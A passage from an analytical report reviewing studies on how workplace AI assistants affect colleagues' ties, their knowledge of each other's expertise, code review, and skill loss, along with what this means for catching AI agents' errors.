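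Even when the assistant answers correctly, the engineer may miss something a colleague would have added. According to TechRadar's *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions* (2026), MyIQ warns that a chatbot's answer lacks the social information and organizational knowledge a colleague would provide. Tomas, for example, might explain the retry rule and then mention that finance has been arguing about it for a year. In BetterUp's survey, 83 percent said AI takes a teammate's place when they need quick information, but only 37 percent said the same of a routine conversation or check-in. People who still have those conversations may pick up some of what the assistant leaves out.

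### Why people prefer to ask AI

Workers turn to AI instead of colleagues mainly for convenience. For its 2025 Work Trend Index, Microsoft surveyed 31,000 workers in 31 countries about their reasons. SmarterArticles reports that 42 percent cited AI's availability at any hour, 30 percent its speed and quality, and 28 percent its ideas on demand.

Embarrassment matters too. *Workers Are Asking AI Agents Questions Over Their Managers* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which workers were 17 times more likely to ask an AI agent an obvious question than to ask their manager. The gap would probably be smaller for a friendly colleague, because managers decide on raises and promotions. Still, the result suggests that embarrassment can affect whether people ask a person at all, even if, as Borgatti and Cross found, the burden of asking has little effect on which colleague they choose.

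In MyIQ's survey, 38 percent of workers said that newer employees had fewer natural opportunities to build relationships because so many routine interactions no longer happened.

People also use AI to avoid imposing on their colleagues. One of Anthropic's interviewees liked not having to feel bad about taking a colleague's time. But some colleagues may miss being asked. SmarterArticles quotes a manager at a building materials company who said, "No one really asks me anything anymore. They just ask Copilot."

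In SurveyMonkey's survey, 23 percent of AI users, and 34 percent of daily users, had told a colleague to ask AI before coming to them. The most common reasons were to make coworkers more self-sufficient (50 percent) and to save time and avoid interruptions (44 percent). Twelve percent said asking AI first was standard practice in their team.

Redirecting a question to the assistant does less immediate harm to the directory than never asking a person. The engineer has found Tomas, he knows what she is working on, and she can come back if the assistant fails. But she has learned that he would rather not be asked. In Borgatti and Cross's terms, she still knows what he knows but has less access to him. After two or three such replies, she will probably stop asking him, and others who saw the replies may do the same. One interviewee at Anthropic disliked how often colleagues now responded with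 "have you asked Claude?"

Workers don't necessarily want less contact overall. In another SurveyMonkey study, described by TechRadar, 77 percent wanted more opportunities to brainstorm with colleagues and 61 percent wanted stronger connections between teams. People also consistently underestimate how much they will enjoy a conversation, according to the BetterUp survey researchers whom Werdmuller quotes. The engineer may therefore choose the assistant each time because it is quicker and less awkward, but still wish at the end of the year that she knew more people in finance.

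## Does using AI weaken the ties through which people learn of each other's expertise?

People who ask their colleagues fewer questions don't necessarily lose touch with them, because AI may leave them more time for other conversations or give them more to contribute. The evidence so far conflicts. Employees at a European firm formed more working ties after they got an AI assistant, while students who shared a group chat with an AI responded less to each other. The studies involved different uses of AI and measured different outcomes, so both results may be right.

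### An assistant that knew the company

The best evidence that AI can add ties comes from a randomized experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm (Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues, 2026, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*). Some employees got an AI assistant customized with the company's knowledge, and the rest worked without it. After three months, those with the assistant had become significantly more central in both the collaboration and knowledge-sharing networks.

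According to Innovative Human Capital, the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and drew on the firm's records, including customer histories, product specifications and past communications. An employee who asked about a customer might therefore also find out which colleagues had dealt with that customer before.

The researchers measured each person's degree centrality, which is the number of ties they have. A tie was incoming if a colleague sought the person out and outgoing if the person reached out to a colleague. Both kinds increased. The table shows the average gain per employee over the three months.

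| Network | With the assistant | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | 7.8 more ties | 1.1 more ties | 6.7 |
| Knowledge sharing | 5.2 more ties | 0.8 more ties | 4.4 |

How much these gains matter depends on how many ties people already had. Five more would double the network of someone who had five but make little difference to someone who had sixty.

New ties to other teams would be more valuable for the directory than ties within a team, because people usually know least about what other teams can do. The teams averaged seven or eight people, so an employee had about six or seven teammates. If each of the 7.8 new collaboration ties was with a different person, at least some were with people in other teams. But if the count treats asking a colleague and being asked by that colleague as two ties, all of them could have been within the team.

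More than 95 percent of employees answered the researchers' surveys. A high response rate is especially useful in a study of networks, because each person who doesn't answer leaves gaps in the records of everyone they deal with. Innovative Human Capital also treats the response rate as a sign that employees used the assistant a great deal, but employees can answer a survey without having used the assistant for weeks. Self-reported ties can also be misleading. If the assistant keeps showing the engineer documents with Tomas's name on them, she may be more likely to name him when a survey asks whom she exchanges knowledge with, even if they talk no more than before.

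### Why an assistant might create ties

Büchsenschuss and colleagues propose two mechanisms. In the first, the "self-automator," the assistant does part of an employee's work, leaving the employee more time for colleagues. In the second, the "knowledge catalyst," the assistant makes employees more valuable as sources of knowledge, so others have more reason to consult them. For example, Tomas could use the assistant to pull up a customer's payment history while he explains a double invoice. His answers would improve, and more people would come to him.

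*The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, another version of the same working paper, keeps the knowledge catalyst mechanism but replaces the self-automator with a "translator" that makes collaboration easier. For example, a salesperson might ask the assistant to explain a technician's jargon and then find the technician easier to talk to. The same results could fit all three mechanisms, so the experiment is better evidence that ties increased than of why they increased.

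The firm's specialists, who worked in technical support, gained more knowledge-sharing ties than its generalists, who worked in sales. In particular, more colleagues sought the specialists out. This is roughly what the knowledge catalyst predicts, since an assistant can search the records but can't easily replace someone who understands the product deeply.

The generalists handled about 3.6 more projects over the three months, a gain about 2.5 projects larger than that of the specialists. This suggests that the assistant saved the generalists the most time. If saved time alone determined who formed new ties, they would have formed the most, but they apparently didn't in the knowledge-sharing network. Innovative Human Capital suggests that the assistant took over some of their work of passing routine information between other people. That would make them less necessary as go-betweens, even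 as it freed them to take on more customers.

The extra projects may themselves have created ties. Three more projects with two unfamiliar colleagues on each would give an employee six new collaborators, even if people sought help the same way as before. She would still learn what these colleagues can do, which would add to the organization's knowledge of who knows what. But these ties would stop forming if the firm ran out of extra projects, or if it responded to higher productivity by employing fewer people.

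The firm's leaders also endorsed the assistant, and employees got training and regular communication about it. They may have met new colleagues at the training sessions or talked with each other about what the assistant could do. In the radio experiments, an hour of training together was enough for students to learn who was good at what. Because the comparison group carried on working without any such program, the experiment can't separate the assistant's effect from that of the program around it. A company that gives its staff only a login and a short manual might see much smaller gains.

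### Would the result hold at other companies?

Most companies differ from this firm in that many employees use assistants that can't search company records, as the KPMG survey found. A public chatbot could still save the engineer time, but it couldn't show her that Tomas solved a similar problem last year or do much to help him answer questions about the company's own customers. Of the three proposed mechanisms, saving time and translating jargon could still work, but the knowledge catalyst would be much weaker.

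Access to company records also makes an assistant a better substitute for colleagues. The assistant in this experiment could answer many questions that employees would otherwise have taken to someone like Tomas, yet employees' ties increased. This is the most encouraging part of the result, because this kind of tool should threaten the directory most.

The effect might also change once everyone has the tool, because employees with an assistant could become popular simply because colleagues without one ask them to look things up. If this had been the main cause, employees without the assistant would have reported many more outgoing ties, but their knowledge-sharing ties grew by only 0.8 in total. Assuming the count covered ties among the 316 employees, most of the new ties must have connected people who both had the assistant. Innovative Human Capital describes network maps that fit this,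 with the employees who had the assistant forming a denser core.

That makes it more likely that a company-wide rollout would also add ties, but doesn't prove it. The people in this core had all gone through the same program. If every employee could search the same records, Tomas would also have less of an advantage over the colleagues who now come to him.

The two versions of the paper differ on how the researchers assigned the assistant. One describes assigning 42 teams at random, while the other refers to assigning members of 42 teams. If whole teams got the assistant, employees experienced something close to a company-wide rollout when working with their own teammates. But there would then have been only about 21 teams in each group, and a few unusually sociable teams could have noticeably affected the averages.

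Three months is also a short time, since most of the damage in both the simple model of directory accuracy and the simulated team appeared later than that. The new ties may not last, either. At the rates Burt's bankers lost new relationships, an employee who gained 6.7 collaborators would have about three left after a year if they shared many mutual contacts, and fewer than one if they shared none. Those rates may not apply to a technology firm, and the assistant might keep creating new ties to replace those that lapse. A follow-up survey a year later would show whether the gain lasted.

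Dillon and colleagues followed workers with Copilot for about twice as long, but they didn't count ties, so their experiment can't confirm or contradict the gains at the European firm.

The models also matter, and much stronger ones have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-4o. People have reason to check an assistant's answers with a specialist if it often makes mistakes, and they still need the specialist for hard problems it can't solve. Newer assistants make fewer mistakes and solve more of the hard problems. They might give employees more time to spend with each other, but the technical support staff could lose some of the questions that had made them more central.

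### Developers who know what AI can't do

The survey of 152 software professionals by Annunziata and colleagues, published in August 2026, also links AI use with more contact between colleagues, though the link is more with how people use AI than with how much they use it. The researchers asked developers whether they knew which tasks to give an AI tool and where their own expertise exceeded the tool's. Those who scored higher on these questions also reported consulting their peers more often.

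The link between discernment and consulting peers was modest. Developers who scored one standard deviation higher on discernment scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on consulting peers. Discernment accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in how much developers consulted each other, so the rest must depend on other factors, such as the team's habits and the difficulty of its work.

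Annunziata and colleagues suggest that people who know the limits of AI are better at recognizing what only a colleague can tell them. An engineer might use an assistant to understand a database error but realize that it has no information about why finance insisted on a particular refund rule, so she asks Tomas. One developer in the survey said that with AI answering the general questions, the questions that reached the team had become more specific.

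The measurements were fairly rough. Answers to the three questions about consultation scored about 0.40 on Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of consistency, well below the usual minimum of 0.70. The questions about discernment scored between 0.38 and 0.52. The researchers point out that alpha tends to be low for short questionnaires, and another measure of consistency gave acceptable results. They still advise trusting the direction of the link more than its size. Random noise in answers usually hides a real link instead of creating a false one, so the roughness alone does not justify dismissing the finding.

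A more serious limitation is that everyone in the survey used AI for at least about half of their work. The survey can compare people who use AI with more or less discernment, but it can't show whether either group consults colleagues more than it would without AI.

A survey taken at one time can find a positive link between discernment about AI and consulting colleagues, even while everyone is consulting colleagues less. Suppose one engineer asked her colleagues 20 questions a month before AI and now asks 12, while another asked 8 and now asks 5. If the first engineer is also more discerning about AI, a survey taken now will link discernment with more consultation, but it will not detect that both engineers have cut their questions by more than a third.

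The causation could also be reversed. Engineers who talk to their colleagues a lot may learn from them what AI does badly, and so become more discerning about using it. Or an experienced manager may encourage both good use of AI and regular discussion. Annunziata and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and recommend following teams over time.

Some of their respondents described a decline. One wrote that "most of us reach for the AI first before a teammate", and others said that AI had reduced communication or made it less necessary to ask for help with bugs. The researchers regard these respondents as a minority and attribute the difference partly to undisciplined use of AI. But these respondents' comments, though few, are the only part of the survey that directly addresses how people's habits changed, which is not what the statistical model tests.

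The survey gives weaker support to the idea that this extra consultation keeps knowledge from becoming isolated. The researchers tested whether discerning use of AI makes knowledge less isolated by increasing consultation, and the effect was not statistically significant. It might be real but too small to detect with 152 people.

### When one person can do the work of two

An experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, suggests one way AI could reduce contact between departments. Between May and July 2024, employees each spent a day in an online workshop developing ideas for their own business units, such as new products or packaging. The analysis covers 791 of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to work alone or in a pair, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development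 and one from the commercial side, as the company's early product teams usually do.

Expert judges then rated the proposals without knowing how their authors had worked. The table compares the ratings with those for proposals by people who worked alone without AI. The last column shows where an average proposal would rank among theirs, assuming the ratings followed a bell curve.

| Who wrote the proposal | Improvement in quality, in standard deviations | Approximate rank |
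|---|---|---|
| A pair without AI | 0.24 | 60th percentile |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 64th percentile |
| A pair with AI | 0.39 | 65th percentile |

One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Once people had AI, adding a colleague from the other department hardly improved the average proposal (last two rows), which may be more troubling for organizations' knowledge of who knows what.

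Without AI, people from research and development tended to suggest technical solutions, while commercial employees leaned toward marketable ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals. A commercial employee could, in effect, get from AI some of the technical perspective she would otherwise have needed from a colleague.

That perspective is one of the main reasons for the two departments to meet. Executives told the researchers that such meetings were hard to schedule and that cultural differences could make them less productive. A manager who sees that one person with AI can produce an equally good proposal might reasonably stop arranging the meetings. The company would save time, but the commercial employee would no longer discover how much her partner knows about packaging materials, and he wouldn't learn what she knows about retailers. They would lose a relationship that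 bridges two groups, the kind Burt found to be most fragile. In BetterUp's survey, people who used AI in place of teammates reported less trust, which gives this concern some support.

Working with AI may also remove some of the social reasons for seeking company. Participants who used it reported a more positive change in their emotions during the task, such as more excitement and less frustration. Some employees may find working alone with AI pleasant enough that they don't miss having a partner.

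But the experiment didn't let people choose whether to work with a colleague, so it can't show that they would stop doing so. The task also ended with a proposal. To make and sell the product, the commercial employee would still need engineers to test it and a factory to produce it, so AI might only delay contact between the departments.

People may also still want a colleague's judgment. The researchers broke the work into stages and found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, while human judgment remained valuable in choosing among them. An employee with ten plausible ideas has a good reason to ask someone in research and development which ones would fail. Engineers at Anthropic also kept bringing their harder questions to colleagues.

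The participants had worked at Procter & Gamble for an average of 10 to 12 years, depending on the group. Many of them presumably already knew people in other departments and had a sense of how they thought. New employees would have no such contacts to rely on.

### An AI that joins the conversation

In most of the cases so far, people consulted AI privately, whether or not they then talked to colleagues. Some companies now also add AI to group conversations as a participant. In *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, published in July 2026, Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested how this affects the people in the group. *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* (Graffius, 2026) describes the experiment and disputes how widely it applies.

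The researchers compared 33 groups that each discussed a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue for 18 minutes in a text chat. Sixteen groups had two undergraduates and an AI called "Clever Lamarr", and the other 17 had three undergraduates. All the students used random nicknames.

The AI talked more than anyone else in its groups but contributed the least new information. Students in those groups responded less to each other than students in all-human groups did, and reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued the students felt. These effects appeared early in the conversation.

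People often learn more about who knows what from a reply than from the original message. If an engineer suggests that the payment system is sending duplicate requests and her colleague Tomas answers that the log rules this out, she learns that he can read the logs and he learns how much she understands. If an AI responds to her first, Tomas may feel no need to add anything, and she learns less about him even though the conversation has just as many messages.

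The comparison is also uneven because the AI groups had two students instead of three, so each student had only one other person who might reply, rather than two. Graffius notes that the researchers used measures per student to reduce this problem, but they could not remove it, because two people talk differently from three whether or not an AI is present. Comparing the AI groups with pairs of students who had no AI would help show how much of the effect came from the AI.

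Graffius, a consultant on teamwork, also argues that the study's results reflect one badly designed participant more than AI teammates in general. Clever Lamarr ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which Graffius considers a low-capability model. It had a fixed personality and a limit of about 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, per message. A more capable AI that spoke only when asked might leave the students more room to talk. This is plausible, but Graffius doesn't test it, and a more capable AI could also give people less reason to respond to each other.

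An earlier experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond talkative chatbots. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) had teams carry out a physical control task in virtual reality. People with an active, humanlike AI teammate communicated less intensely and were less engaged. Their teams also performed worse than all-human teams, especially when the task became harder. These effects persisted even as people came to view the AI more favorably, so getting used to an AI teammate may not be enough to restore communication.

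AI may also change how teammates talk to each other. In *AI's Social Forcefield*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) argue from two studies that AI is not a neutral tool in a team, because people coordinate their language, thinking and social behavior with it as they do with each other. Teammates who pick up an assistant's vocabulary might understand each other more easily, but they might also start to sound alike, which would make it harder to tell from a conversation who knows the subject.

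Neither the chat nor the virtual reality task closely resembles ordinary teamwork. Colleagues usually know each other's names, have different areas of expertise and expect to meet again. The students had 18 minutes to discuss a moral question on which none of them was likely to be the expert. The experiments show that an AI can crowd out human conversation while it is taking part, but not whether colleagues would make up for this afterward, for instance by continuing the discussion over lunch.

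### Ties, talk and output

The table compares the four main studies. Each used AI in a different way, and only the experiment at the European firm counted ties.

| Study | How people used AI | Period | Main outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Büchsenschuss and colleagues | An assistant with company knowledge, in their ordinary work | Three months | Ties | More ties with AI |
| Annunziata and colleagues | Various AI tools, in their ordinary work | One survey | Reported consultation of peers | More among discerning users |
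| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | A tool for a single assignment | One day | Quality and content of proposals | One person with AI matched a pair without it |
| UC Irvine experiment | A member of a group chat | 18 minutes | Conversation and sense of belonging | People responded less to each other |

How the AI fit into people's work probably explains much of the difference. At the European firm, an employee could consult the assistant before or after talking to a colleague, so it didn't compete for attention during the conversation. In the student groups, reading and answering the AI's messages took attention away from messages from people. A company could see both effects at once if its staff used a private assistant at their desks and an AI participant in their meetings.

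The outcomes also measure different things, since someone can have more ties and still talk less in each conversation. Suppose the engineer used to spend an hour a week with Tomas and now spends ten minutes each with him and four others. She has five ties instead of one, but ten minutes less conversation in total. She can name more people who might help with an invoice, but she may know less about what each is good at. Knowing more people may be better for a simple referral, but she would need to know Tomas well to judge whether he would catch a subtle error in a billing change.

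Output is even weaker evidence about contact. The Procter & Gamble experiment shows that people can do some kinds of work without a colleague, but people often keep working together when the work doesn't require it, perhaps because they enjoy it or their manager insists on it. At the European firm, employees completed more projects and also had more ties, so higher productivity doesn't have to reduce contact.

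The studies cover such different periods that their results could occur one after another in the same company. An AI that joins a meeting might reduce conversation from the first day, while a private assistant creates new ties over several months. Those ties might later fade as people realize they can manage without each other. Nobody has followed the same employees for long enough to test this.

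### Did people know more about each other?

None of these studies reports how accurately employees knew their colleagues' expertise. Büchsenschuss and colleagues show that employees with the assistant had more ties. Borgatti and Cross found that people tend to consult colleagues whose knowledge they know about and value, so the employees with the assistant probably learned about more people's expertise. But an employee can contact a colleague because the assistant displayed their name, find that they can't help, and still count them as a tie.

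The employees also became more satisfied with their access to knowledge, according to Innovative Human Capital. They may have known better whom to ask, or they may no longer have needed to know because the assistant found the answer, so the increase in satisfaction doesn't show whether they learned more about who knows what.

Annunziata and colleagues come closer, because they asked about awareness of teammates' expertise. But they relied on self-reports and had no separate record of what the teammates knew. Leonardi's study showed that such self-reports are a poor substitute for a test.

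A better experiment would combine the methods of the European firm study with Leonardi's. Researchers would ask employees what their colleagues know, check the answers against other evidence, and then give some of the employees an AI assistant. They would repeat the questions several times over at least a year and count how many colleagues each person could describe.

A trial due to end on February 28, 2027, should at least show how AI changes whom people consult. De Stefano and Oseguera (2026) registered it as *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* for researchers at Georgetown and Oxford. They planned to hire 330 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork to produce real work for a client. Of these, 110 would work alone and 220 in pairs, and about half of each group would have access to AI. All could consult a supervisor with information about the firm.

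The researchers record every message on a platform they built, so they don't have to rely on people's memories of whom they asked. They will count how often workers consult their partner and supervisor, and note whether they do so before or after drafting their own part. This could show whether people with AI ask fewer questions, or ask them later, after working out what they can on their own. They will also sort the exchanges by content, which should show whether routine questions disappear while harder ones remain.

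Workers in some pairs earn a bonus based on how expert judges rate their work, while workers in other pairs earn one based on how their partner rates them as a collaborator. If AI reduces consultation only in pairs paid for their output, a company might keep people consulting each other by rewarding them for helping. However, the trial may miss effects smaller than about 0.40 standard deviations. If workers consulted their partner ten times on average, with a standard deviation of five, that would be a change of two consultations.

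The planned data might allow a rough estimate of directory accuracy, though the registration doesn't list it as an outcome. After the task, workers will rate their partner, and independent experts will judge each part of the finished work. Comparing the ratings with the experts' judgments would show whether people with AI were better or worse at recognizing how good their partner was. The test would cover only what two strangers learn about each other during a single assignment.

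## Does this make agents' errors harder to catch?

A company can miss an AI agent's error because nobody suspects it, because the suspicion never reaches someone who knows the subject, or because that person doesn't see the problem. Several studies show that people now look less closely at new code, but the evidence that AI weakens their skills is mixed. Researchers know least about whether doubts reach the right person, which depends on the organization's knowledge of who knows what.

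### Doubting, finding and recognizing

Suppose an agent stops the double invoices by deleting the second one whenever a payment fails. Customers stop complaining, and the change looks reasonable. But when a failed payment and its retry fall in different months, finance needs both invoices to close its books. Tomas knows this, but nobody has written it down.

People catch the error only if someone doubts the change, the doubt reaches Tomas or another person who understands billing, and that person recognizes the error. The chance of catching it is the product of the chances of these three steps. If people doubt half of the agent's errors, 80 percent of those doubts reach an expert, and the expert recognizes 80 percent of those errors, people catch 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 percent, of the agent's errors. These numbers, like the others in the table, are assumptions.

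| Assumed situation | Someone doubts the output | The doubt reaches an expert | The expert recognizes the error | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good directory, skilled experts | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Poorer directory | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Poorer directory, less skilled experts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% |

Reaching the right expert depends on the directory. If the engineer takes her doubt to someone who last worked on billing two years ago, he may tell her that the change is fine. Recognizing the error depends on the expert's skill. Whether the engineer doubts the change at all depends partly on her skill, but also on how much time she has and whether she thinks checking is her job.

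In this example, people catch less than half as many errors as before, but they were already missing most of them. Out of 100 errors, they now miss 85 instead of 68. An agent that made 20 percent fewer errors would make up for this, because 85 percent of 80 is also 68. But if the company used agents to make twice as many changes at the same error rate, people would miss 170.

An engineer who can recognize an agent's error herself doesn't need to find an expert. Not knowing who knows what therefore does the most harm when the person checking the work doesn't know enough to spot the error, which will often happen if agents let people change code they don't understand.

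### People look less closely at each change

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Developers submitted an average of 21 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labeled about 90 percent of the changes as written by AI.

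The number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The company coped mostly by using automated reviewers.

| Share of changes that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

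Comments are only a rough sign of attention, because a reviewer can study a change carefully and approve it without comment. But the share of changes that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent, and colleagues can't question changes they don't see.

The problem seems to have been that reviewers had too many changes to read, not that they were especially careless with the AI-written ones. After the company set its target, changes labeled as AI-written got about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to approval.

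He and colleagues also point out that code review spreads knowledge among developers. An automated review might catch the same bug in the engineer's change that Tomas would, but the engineer and Tomas would learn nothing about each other. Fewer human reviews could therefore make people less likely to doubt a change and, over time, less likely to know whom to ask.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 percent as many comments per thousand lines on changes that used AI as they did on changes in early 2024, and 46 percent as many on changes without detectable AI use. The decline in both groups suggests that reviewers had less time for everything, though some changes in the second group may have used AI that left no trace.

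In open-source software, AI also seems to help people change code they don't own. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that such people submitted 67.5 percent of the changes that a person and an AI made together. Most of these joint changes closed without an explicit review. Those by people with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those by core members, while the pattern was the reverse for changes made without AI.

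If a company worked this way, the engineer could change Tomas's billing code without him seeing the change. Before she had an agent, she would probably have had to ask him how the code worked, and he might have warned her about finance. However, AI-assisted changes by outsiders may often be small and safe, and such changes need less review.

### Whose job is it to check?

People may also check work less carefully if they feel somebody else is responsible for it. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes how Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) tested this with managers in human resources and finance. The managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same in every case, but the researchers randomly told the managers that the author was an AI tool, an AI employee called Alex-3 or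 a human employee called Alex.

Across all 813 usable responses, the author's label made no statistically significant difference. It mattered only among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their organization charts, about 23 percent of those surveyed. HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that in this group, managers who thought an AI employee had written the documents did about 16 percent worse at detecting errors than those who thought an AI tool had.

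BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 percent fewer errors, but doesn't mention that this applied only to those whose companies listed agents on the org chart. If 23 percent of the 813 participants worked at such companies, the finding rests on about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. These companies probably differ from others in many ways, so the experiment doesn't show that listing agents made their managers less careful. Still, it makes sense that the label would matter most to people who already think of AI as a colleague.

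The managers who caught fewer errors were also more likely to ask for someone else to review the work. In *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp of BCG describes this as "passing the buck." But passing work on can be sensible. If the engineer sends a billing change to Tomas because she isn't sure about it, the company is more likely to catch the error than if she spends another hour on it herself. If she sends it to whoever is free, the second reviewer may know less than she does, while both feel safer because two people have looked. The experiment measured whether managers asked for another review but didn't test whether they knew whom to ask.

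### Do experts lose their skill?

Even if the engineer brings her doubt to Tomas, he may no longer be skilled enough to see the error. Some of Anthropic's staff worry about losing the skills they need to supervise Claude. In a BCG Henderson Institute survey of 70 senior executives, half said they already saw deskilling in their organizations, but these were their impressions, and nobody tested their employees.

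The best-known measurements come from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and an AI tool can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of four Polish centers that introduced such a tool in late 2021. After that, doctors there performed some colonoscopies with the tool and others without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

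Before an AI tool was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterward, when they worked without the tool, they did so in 22.4 percent of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but this could have been chance. Detection of advanced adenomas hardly changed.

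The study wasn't a randomized comparison of doctors with and without experience of AI, so something else may have caused the decline. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, but this should have raised the detection rate, since doctors find adenomas more often in men. Zhou also notes that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find.

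Workload is another possible explanation. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors might instead have changed their habits, for example by getting used to the AI pointing things out.

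A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

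| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in the less experienced doctors' rate between the first and last periods. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest loss. The results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

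Both findings could also be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for some patients. Any decline might therefore disappear once doctors work alone again. Tomas's situation would be more like the Polish doctors', because his company is unlikely to take its agents away. If he usually relies on AI to point out problems, he may look less carefully when he has to find one that it missed, even if he could recover his old sharpness after a few months without AI.

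Finding polyps is also a narrow visual task that doctors repeat many times a day. Tomas's knowledge of what finance needs is more like a remembered fact, and he may keep it for years without practice. He is more likely to lose his familiarity with the code if agents rewrite it every few weeks.

### Do beginners acquire the skill?

People who are still learning may have more to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All of them had up to 35 minutes, then took a quiz on the library without AI.

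The group with AI scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which Shen and Tamkin describe as a 17 percent difference, and wasn't significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to catch an agent's mistakes. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them on their own, which probably taught them more.

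How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The table shows three of the six patterns that the researchers identified.

| How they used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked AI to find or fix problems | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

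These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or capable, so the table can't show that copying their approach would help everyone.

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when they hand it to AI but questions what this means at work. The assistant in the study Goedecke discusses ran on GPT-4o, which was already old at the time, and about half of the people with AI spent most of their time retyping its code. Excluding them, the AI group was 25 percent faster. Goedecke also argues that people who work faster may learn more overall. Someone who learned 75 percent as much from each task would need to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount.

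By that arithmetic, the developers who doubled their output could be learning more than before. But Goedecke suspects they would gain breadth and lose depth. Knowing a little about many parts of a system might help the engineer doubt a strange change to the billing code, but saying exactly what is wrong with it takes deeper knowledge.

Other experiments have found that AI can either help or harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes one by Contractor and Reyes, in which access to an assistant raised people's scores by 0.27 standard deviations when they later worked without it. Most of the gain remained after a week. Those who asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they no longer had it. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, people did worse on their own after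 using AI, especially if they had asked for solutions rather than hints.

This is a particular worry with agents, because people use them mainly to get work done. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of learning to be greater with agents than with the chat assistant they tested, since people don't have to think through their questions in the same way. A junior engineer can still ask an agent to explain its changes, but she has to choose to do so after the job is finished.

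*The Hidden Costs of Coding With Generative AI* (Anderson, Parker and Tan, 2025) argues that inexperienced developers are more likely to miss the technical debt that AI creates. Technical debt is the future work that results from shortcuts. For example, an agent might copy the refund rules into three places instead of reusing one version. The program works, but when finance changes a rule, somebody has to find and update all three copies.

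One developer told Anderson and colleagues that with AI, "a junior engineer can write as fast as a senior engineer" but without the same sense of what problems the code might cause. They suggest that companies consider avoiding AI-generated code altogether when inexperienced developers are working on an old system. They base their argument on interviews, trade publications and economic modeling, so they don't measure how much more technical debt a junior developer misses than a senior one. They also recommend that senior developers use code reviews to coach juniors, which would be difficult at a company where each reviewer's load has just doubled.

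### What a reversal rate can miss

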